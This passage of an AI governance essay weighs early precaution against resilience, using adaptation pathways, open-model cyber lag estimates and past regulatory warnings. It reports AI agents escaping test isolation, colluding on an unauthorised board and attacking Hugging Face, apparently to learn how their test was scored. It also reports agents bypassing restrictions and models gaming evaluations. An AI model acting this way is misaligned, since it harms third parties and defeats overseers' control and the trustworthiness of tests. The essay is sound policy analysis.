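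No review has yet had to trigger the largest measure, a new barrier. The plan is therefore evidence that an agency can keep monitoring and revising for over a decade, but weaker evidence that it will build the barrier in time.

### Adapting society to AI

Climate planners distinguish mitigation, which reduces emissions, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from the warming that still happens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. Developers and governments can change which capabilities exist and who can use them, while adaptation reduces the harm that follows from whatever capabilities and access there are.

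Their main argument for adaptation is that capabilities become harder to control as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control everyone who could build such a model would have more developers to supervise every year.

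Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, so that criminals send fewer emails (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails that do arrive (defence). It can plant false documents on its servers, so that criminals who break in gain less (remedy).

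Bernardi and colleagues then propose a repeating cycle in which people identify and forecast risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure the results. This is close to the Thames reviews, but it does not require anyone to state in advance when a measure will stop working or when the next one must begin. Adding those two steps would turn the cycle into a pathway. These steps matter because evidence alone can take a long time to produce action. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, people widely understood the harm from smoking decades before governments did much to reduce it.

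### The adaptation buffer

People can start adapting to a dangerous capability before most potential attackers have it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first AI system with such a capability and the capability becoming widely available.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards. She accepts the danger but doubts that such a policy could work for long. The most advanced AI keeps getting more expensive to train, but any given level of capability quickly gets cheaper to reach. If an AI that can help a novice attack a power grid needs a giant data centre at first, it may need only a powerful home computer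 a couple of years later. Regulators would then have to watch ever more people, and their controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would rather use the delay to strengthen defences, for example by helping power companies secure their systems or by stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. Governments and companies can gain more time by somewhat slowing the spread of dangerous models or by forecasting a capability earlier. Toner's buffer can begin with a clear forecast, before any system has the capability, but the period after the first system has it is easier to measure.

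### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag of open-weight models is a reasonable estimate of that part. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it privately, and users can often remove its safeguards. By contrast, people can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor them and withdraw access.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from about four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On simulated attacks with many steps, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months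 before it. The simulated attacks are more like real ones, but AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

Epoch AI, a research group, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind leading models in both general and cyber capability. Its *Open-weight models* put the general lag at about 3 months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated that figure in May in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) added a figure for cyber tasks in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate cyber estimate by Lyptus Research.

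| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber figures are fairly close to each other but show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag had narrowed, while the newest estimate is near the top of AISI's range and uses a different method. Individual models also vary a lot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a score of 32.2 percent for one prominent open model, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. One model's low score gives defenders little reassurance, because attackers can pick whichever open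 model is best.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so its own figures may slightly overstate the gap. Theft of a closed model, or a way around its safeguards, would end the buffer early. A planner who wants to be ready in time should use the short end of the range.

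### When a twelve-month defence has to start

Suppose a defence takes 12 months to deploy. Work has to start 5 months before the first system has the capability if the buffer is 7 months, and 8 months before if the buffer is 4 months. If the capability doubles every four months, the trigger formula implies that work should begin when the best models have reached between 25 and 42 percent of the dangerous level.

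If people wait for the first dangerous system before they start, they will finish 5 to 8 months after attackers can download a similar one. If a defence takes only 3 months, they can start it a month after the first system appears, even if attackers can download a similar one just 4 months after that first system. They can therefore act on a test result instead of a forecast.

This is a good reason to split long projects into parts. If designing systems, training staff and choosing suppliers take 6 of the 12 months, a hospital can do that work early and leave only 6 months of installation. It could then wait for the first dangerous system before starting installation if it had a 7-month buffer, but with a 4-month buffer it would still have to start 2 months before that system arrived.

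The 12 months must include the time that users take to adopt a defence. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that an open model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Until users receive a published fix, it can help attackers more than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a similar imbalance, in that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

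### Where AI differs from the sea

AI is harder to track than sea level, which is a single quantity that anyone can measure in centimetres. AI has many capabilities, and people disagree about how to measure the dangerous ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that political infighting and confusion over measurement were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. The method can still work with many indicators, since the Thames plan itself needs ten, but planners would do better to draw up a separate pathway for each danger than one for AI as a whole.

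Engineers can also calculate when a wall will be too low, but nobody can yet calculate the level of AI capability at which staff training or a particular security system stops working. People would have to find these tipping points by testing defences against the best available models, and repeat the tests as both improve.

The speed of AI progress is easier to allow for, by reviewing more often. An AI capability that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold in the five years between reviews on the Thames. The agency allows 30 years between choosing a barrier option and finishing it, which is enough time for six reviews. For a defence that took 12 months to put in place, six reviews would mean one every two months.

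Adapting in stages is harder when capability jumps suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Suppose a planner had expected that capability 7 months later and intended to start a 12-month defence 8 months before the expected date. The defence would have been only one month along when the model arrived. If open models then followed after the usual 4 to 7 months, people would have been exposed for 4 to 7 months before the defence was finished.

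Open models might take longer to match a jump than to match steady progress, and AISI warns that its estimate of their lag does not predict how soon they will. The wait was short on at least one test. Kumari reports that an open model released in August scored almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own comparison (*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Although Anthropic competes with that model's developer, the result is a reason not to count on extra time.

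Another difference is that attackers, unlike the sea, react to defences by switching to weaker targets or changing their methods. Companies may also react, by releasing models openly sooner. Bernardi and colleagues expect better defences to make open release safer, which is a benefit, but earlier releases would also shorten the buffer for the next capability.

This contrast with flooding is only partial, because people respond to flood walls even if the sea doesn't. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, points out that dams and dikes can encourage new building and so change the choices available later. A protected floodplain may fill with houses, which makes the next flood more destructive. The Environment Agency therefore has good reason to track people and property as well as water. Planners for AI could similarly track how many hospitals or power companies depend on systems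 that AI can attack.

Planners can still follow the same steps in order for AI risks, listing the measures, finding out what would make each one fail, and starting the next one early enough. Dates fixed decades ahead and reviews every five years are not suited to these risks.

### A pathway for cyberattacks

A hospital could apply the method to cyberattacks as follows. The stages are illustrative, but some of the signs have already appeared.

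| Measure | Stops being enough when | Sign to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Install security updates within a month | Attackers can quickly turn published fixes into attacks | Open models do this in tests |
| Install updates automatically and isolate critical systems | Widely available AI can break into well-defended networks unaided | Closed models do this in tests |
| Have a response team watch the network day and night, and practise working without computers | AI can evade or overwhelm the team | Closed models do this in tests with defenders present |

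The Firefox experiment is the first sign, so monthly updates are no longer enough. A result from December 2026 comes close to being the second. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

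The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and unusual, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. No people or AI systems were responding to the attack, so the test provides no evidence about the third stage. AISI could look for that tipping point by repeating the test with a response team.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Under a pathway, the centre would also have stated beforehand which result would prompt this advice and what organisations should do next. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra about three months before AISI published the result. If an open model matches it 4 to 7 months after that release, organisations will have had only 1 to 4 months' warning.

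OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an existing plan with some of the same features. Its High and Critical levels call for safeguards in stages. A full pathway would add the capability at which each set of safeguards stops working and the time needed to build the next set. It would also have to cover more than one company. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open models, whose release ends the buffer.

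### Which AI risks suit the method

Adapting in stages works best for cyberattacks by criminals. The capability usually appears first in closed models, where defenders can study it, and many defences take only months to put in place. Biological attacks are harder because, although developers can monitor how much their models help novices, measures such as vaccine factories may take years. If a factory took three years and the buffer was again 4 to 7 months, work would have to start 29 to 32 months before the first dangerous system. Few forecasts are reliable that far ahead, so it makes more sense to start such measures now than to wait for a warning sign. AISI's lag covers only cyber capability, and the lag in biology could be different.

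Gradual disempowerment, like sea-level rise, is slow and has many possible indicators. For a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures that could be taken in sequence. Governments could restrict automated decisions in critical roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, then require human oversight and audits, and finally remove AI decision-makers that cause harm. Removal works only while people can still take the task back, so that ability is the sign to monitor. An organisation could test it with regular drills, but would have to act on a bad result while the earlier measures still seemed to be working.

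The method is weakest against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Toner leaves this danger out of her argument because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons in human hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Lawfare adds that some of the most serious future risks might come from systems that companies use internally. Such a system could do harm before its release, so there would be no buffer, and a defence that takes 12 months to prepare would have to start 12 months before the system existed. A developer can still tighten its controls in stages as weaker models improve, but must finish each stage before training the model that needs it.

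## Do cheap early measures beat waiting for clearer evidence?

A developer that must finish its defences before it trains a dangerous system has to pay for them before anyone can show that the system will be dangerous. Governments face the same difficulty when they write rules. Some researchers want governments to start now with inexpensive measures. Others want them to wait for better evidence before restricting AI, and meanwhile to make society harder to damage.

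When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI models in September 2024, he argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect this and similar statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, and reply that a government that demands too much evidence before acting may never get it.

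### The case for acting on weak evidence

The evidence dilemma first appeared in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make a risk impossible to reduce by the time strong evidence arrived. It described two partial solutions. One is an early-warning system, in which new evidence of danger triggers a specified measure. The other is a proof-of-safety rule, under which a developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so an inconclusive test stops the release.

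The 2026 edition gives a reason to doubt that waiting will bring clearer evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. If this continues, test results could become less trustworthy as models become more dangerous. Real cases are adding to the evidence about scams and cyberattacks, but evidence about future capabilities still comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The edition makes no policy recommendations and leaves governments to choose between early and late action.

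Casper and colleagues add that the existing evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers find it easier to measure a model's performance than its effects on society, and many work for the companies that regulation would affect. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights safely before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been 39 percent.

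Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a research head at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later called the demand for proof "a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that waiting is wrong. In all four examples the warnings were right, and a company that benefits from delay can still have a sound argument for it.

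*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, by Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), gives a more general reason to act early. In systems with many connected parts, damage can spread from one part to the next, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts. The case for intervening can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because the damage has spread too far for the intervention to work. The paper's main analogy is a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread. Suppose 100 people are infected, the number doubles every three days, and health officials can trace the contacts of 500 people. Tracing can still contain the outbreak after six days, when there are 400 cases, but not after nine days, when there are 800.

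The analogy fits some AI risks better than others. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies have built into their products could spread harm in this way, and so could a system that copies itself. Harm that grows in proportion to use, such as harm from bad medical advice, does not escape control at a particular moment, and a regulator who acts a year late can still prevent most of the harm yet to come.

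In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law and holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Even if a court accepted their argument, it would establish only that states must act, while the main dispute is over which measures they should take.

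### The case for restraint and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject policies based on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the makeup of the deck. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they give personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

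They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, and further measurements then settled the question. Waiting made sense because the measurements were quick and any impact was seven years away. With AI, nobody knows when the danger would come or whether the right measurements exist.

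Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to catch most dangerous systems, because an organisation will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. A system that took orders too literally would fail those early trials. They accept that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem that better tools can help solve. Bengio and colleagues' findings weaken this part of their case most, because if a model can tell when people are testing it, good behaviour in early trials is less reliable evidence of what it will do later.

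Their objection to precaution is also political. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Funding better defences imposes less on people who doubt the danger than requiring a licence to build a model. This explains why they accept some early measures and reject others whose estimated benefits might be just as large.

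A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, objects, as Toner does, that keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands would require ever more intrusive controls. It argues that restrictions on chips would delay access by only months. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and finally the publication of research. Earlier attempts of this kind went badly. The US government, for example, restricted the export of encryption software and even investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows that an early rule can be badly wrong but can sometimes be reversed.

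Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to look for flaws in the computer systems of hospitals and schools, and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the early internet as a precedent. Teenagers brought down major websites, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded with automated testing, better updates and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

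Resilience also requires spending before the harm occurs, so calling this position "waiting" would be misleading. Its main weakness is that governments have not done much of it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is poor at providing, while a president can impose a restriction alone. Resilience also works only if people survive the shock with enough control to respond. That makes it a good answer to a wave of cyberattacks but a poor one to an irreversible loss of control, a risk Kapoor and Narayanan consider too speculative to guide policy.

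The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes most of this disagreement to how fast people expect AI to progress. It forecasts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop that leads to far more capable systems. People who expect that will not rely on institutions that took a decade or more to adapt to the internet. Slower progress would leave more time for the trials, repairs and new habits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

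Early rules may also outlast the beliefs behind them, which is another argument for restraint. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that each change to a law means a new political fight, possibly with a different balance of power. Creating an agency is also hard to reverse. Early rules may protect large companies, which can afford lawyers when their smaller rivals can't. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this concern about policies that limit who may build powerful AI, which would leave fewer companies in the market and make a failure at any one of them more serious.

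### Measures that produce evidence

Both sides support measures meant mainly to gather information. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help remove it.

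They list 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, monitor how people use the models, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to evaluate models. By their count, the European Union had nine measures fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States each had one, a national AI institute.

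Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, because these would help whichever side is right about AI. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence about measures such as encouraging open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures make society more resilient, but they could also make a superintelligence harder to control.

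A measure that produces evidence is worth having if the evidence could change a decision. Suppose an incident-reporting rule costs developers $50 million a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of revealing a flaw early enough to prevent $5 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $100 million a year, twice the cost. But reports reduce a danger only if somebody reads them and has the power to respond. If regulators act on only half of what they learn, the expected benefit falls to $50 million and the rule breaks even.

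Reports are also limited by what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in emails, since a court may later see them. They expect mandatory documentation to reverse this incentive, especially if courts can compare developers' records, because a company with thin records would then look careless. That seems plausible for dangers a company already knows how to test for, but a company could still avoid running a test whose result it would not want to report.

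Karnofsky applies the same idea to risk management, which he thinks AI companies should develop the way they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them as they learn. On this view, an if-then commitment is a rough first version, and critics should ask how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it has listed. He argued that the alternative in 2024 was almost no risk management while the science matured, which could take decades. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

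More companies have since adopted safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. But revisions can also weaken commitments, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Frequent revision is therefore a poor measure of progress unless outsiders also check whether the changes strengthen or weaken the commitments.

Governments can't revise laws that quickly, so Karnofsky suggests three ways to legislate without settling the details in advance. A law could require companies to publish their safety practices and have outsiders audit them. A government could create an institute that publishes findings but can't enforce them, and give it more power if it earns trust. Or a law could set out when people may sue over harm from AI and leave each case to the courts. This last option is poorly suited to a catastrophe that peaks late, because nobody could sue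 afterward.

Rules that allow for revision often don't specify what should prompt it. Kolt and colleagues examined four major frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all could be revised but none specified what information should lead to a revision. They do not think this is necessarily a flaw, since very detailed rules work poorly when something unexpected happens. The lack of an agreed trigger is more serious for a risk that peaks late.

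### What "cheap" can hide

Each of the 15 measures may be cheap, but the costs add up. Suppose each one costs a developer $1 million a year in each of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared. The total is $105 million a year, which is about 0.5 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and more than twice the revenue of a start-up with $50 million. If all seven governments accepted the same documents, the total would fall to $15 million, still 30 percent of the start-up's revenue.

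Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones and that leading developers have already promised to do much of what process rules require. They would also apply some rules only above a certain level of computing power or spending, which would exempt most start-ups. Such a limit is a crude guide to danger, but a company wrongly included would only face some unnecessary paperwork. The reply is convincing for rules that require documents, but weaker for measures such as an outside risk assessment that delays every release by a month, because the delay also postpones any benefits to the public.

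Some companies fear that information gathered under mild rules will lead to strict ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. This answer is right but incomplete. A company that expects strict rules to follow has a reason to oppose the mild ones too, so the mild rules may be harder to pass than their light burden suggests.

People who raise false alarms can lose credibility. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, criticises people who proposed detailed rules for superintelligence before anyone knew what such systems would be like. He thinks the proposals were easy to misinterpret and mostly turned out not to apply. He would first work on more immediate problems, such as how AI affects jobs and how well governments understand the technology, so that policymakers can make good decisions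 later.

When officials act early and no disaster follows, how much credibility they lose depends on what they claimed. A minister who closes an industry because disaster is near will find it hard to do so again if nothing happens. But a minister who requires incident reports because nobody knows how common incidents are has made no prediction, so a year with few incidents is a useful result. This favours measures that gather evidence over measures that need strong evidence to justify them, at least while the evidence is weak.

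The objection that weak rules may displace strong ones is harder to answer. A legislature that has passed a reporting law can tell voters it has dealt with AI and move on. Suppose a weak rule would prevent 5 percent of the expected harm and a strong one 50 percent. If the strong rule has a 40 percent chance of passing when there is no weak rule, the expected reduction is 20 percent. Passing the weak rule first gives the same expected reduction if it lowers the strong rule's chance to about 33 percent, and a smaller one if it lowers that chance further.

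Karnofsky would answer that early rules make strong ones more likely, because they train officials and show what works. In the example, if the weak rule raised the strong rule's chances to 50 percent, the expected reduction would be 27.5 percent. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. A legislature can limit the danger by giving a weak rule an expiry date, which forces legislators to revisit the subject, although they may then let the rule lapse.

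### What past warnings show

The European Environment Agency has collected the best-known evidence that governments act too late. Its 2001 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, covers 14 cases from 1896 to 2000, including asbestos, benzene, overfishing, acid rain and mad cow disease (Agriculture XPRT). According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the contributors organised their chapters around four set questions and tried to judge past decisions by what people knew at the time. The harms from the failures they described included hundreds of thousands of deaths from a cancer that asbestos causes. A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 case studies, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2013).

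The cases show that governments can ignore a sound warning for a long time, with great harm to people, but not how often warnings are sound. The European Environment Agency chose its cases to learn from failure and acknowledges that most are missed alarms. If there were 100 comparable warnings over the same period, about 30 missed alarms would be a strong argument for acting on all of them, but if there were 10,000, acting on all of them might have done more harm than good. The first volume's editors also looked for false alarms, but edie reports that they found none strong enough to include.

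Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for false alarms more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They defined a regulatory false positive as a rule against a danger that was minor or did not exist, then searched the literature for alleged false alarms and interviewed experts on regulation. Of the 88 cases they found, only four met the definition. Hansen and Tickner revisited the subject in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the EEA's second volume.

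Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5 percent, were genuine false alarms. Critics had singled out these cases, so one would expect them to include more false alarms than a random sample of precautionary rules, which makes the low count more striking. It also means that 4.5 percent is not the rate at which such rules turn out to be unnecessary. But some false alarms may never be noticed, because once a government bans a substance, fewer people have a reason to study it, and evidence that it is safe may never appear.

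The count also depends on how the researchers classified doubtful cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. If only a quarter of the other 84 cases were harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 4.5 to 28 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that critics had overstated their list of false alarms, but its own count of them is weakly supported.

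Neither body of work applies easily to AI. Most of the cases concern chemicals, diseases and natural resources, where scientists could already measure harm to some people or animals. Warnings about a late-peaking risk from AI concern systems that do not exist yet. The record also gives every case equal weight, although missing one real hazard, such as asbestos, may do more harm than imposing dozens of unnecessary rules.

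### Whether a warning shot would prompt action

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that a warning shot will change minds while there is still time, as some people hope who expect early measures to fail politically. A near miss seldom makes the news. When harm occurs, investigators may take months to discover that AI played a part, and by then attention has moved on. For example, a cyberattack that used AI could look like the work of an unusually skilled gang. Similarly, serious discussion of whether Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory began only years after the pandemic.

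Leicht also fears that the first shock will concern the wrong problem. Developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so a lesser one, such as a fake video that causes a stock market panic, may come first. Politicians will then take positions and write laws with fake videos in mind, and later shocks will change policy less. Good safeguards could also remove the small warnings. If they stop casual criminals but not determined groups, the first visible harm may be large.

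The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, is even more pessimistic. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to its 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system clever enough to defeat humanity would give no warning. A visible disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could conclude that the solution was a smarter one. MIRI too cites Covid-19 as a precedent, because the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although few scientists do such work and a ban would have been inexpensive.

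Shocks sometimes produce drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. MIRI's supplement attributes this to officials who already wanted to do it. Leicht and MIRI disagree about much else, but both think that a shock mostly helps those who have prepared for it. A government that wants to use a warning shot therefore needs to draft a law and train staff beforehand, which is itself early action.

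### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

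Companies reacted within weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 52 days after the attack ended. Anthropic, which had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

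On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Neither promise limited the pace of AI development, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

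After another incident on 20 September, in which an agent bypassed internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

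The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier, according to Reuters. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and a US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI.

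By early October, none of these steps had placed a new legal duty on a developer. New York's RAISE Act is binding and takes effect in January 2027, but the state had finalised it by April, before the attack. A European Union law that entered into force on 27 July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, though it came too soon to be a response to the attack.

Some of Leicht's fears did not come true. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended, and the discussion was about controlling AI agents, the problem the attack revealed. The September incident also produced a broader pause than the July attack, so the first shock had not used up the companies' willingness to react. But OpenAI could examine its own agents' records, and investigators might have needed much longer to trace an attack by criminals running an open model on their own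 computers.

The case partly fits MIRI's account, because the companies' first responses were mostly steps they could take on their own authority, while governments had no new law ready to pass. Twelve weeks is a short time for a legislature, so the lack of a law by October is weak evidence about whether one would follow. The lack of a law still matters for a risk that could peak within eighteen months.

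One case can show that a warning shot can prompt costly voluntary action, but not how much of that action the attack caused. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might reach its Critical level for cyberattacks, and this alone could have led to some of the same precautions. The case also can't show what would happen after a disaster with many deaths, or whether a company would pause for a year instead of a few weeks.

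### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute depends on how quickly delay makes action less effective. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance that the danger was real, waiting was better only if late action could avert more than 70 percent of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that figure and still prefer to wait, because they expect people to notice and correct most harms as AI spreads. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, or who is thinking of Kolt and colleagues' pandemic, will expect late action to avert much less than 70 percent of the loss.

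Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Thousands of people were dying each week during that delay. Governments could act to shorten such delays before an emergency, without first settling how dangerous AI is.

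The sides also disagree sharply about how burdensome early rules are, but mainly for rules that restrict who may build or release AI. They broadly agree that registration, incident reports and whistleblower protections are worth the burden. Even Shah and colleagues, who reject waiting for proof of severe harm, accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how many useful models a restriction had kept from the people who defend hospitals and banks, since estimates of compliance costs seldom include that loss.

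Finally, they disagree about whether evidence will arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research and monitoring to reduce much of the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues think this will happen only if governments require companies to produce the evidence, and MIRI thinks there may be no unmistakable sign until it is too late. The answer may well differ between risks. Tests and real attacks already provide evidence about cyber capabilities, and people can repair most of the damage from a cyberattack. For a loss of control, evidence that convinces everyone may not come until it has happened.
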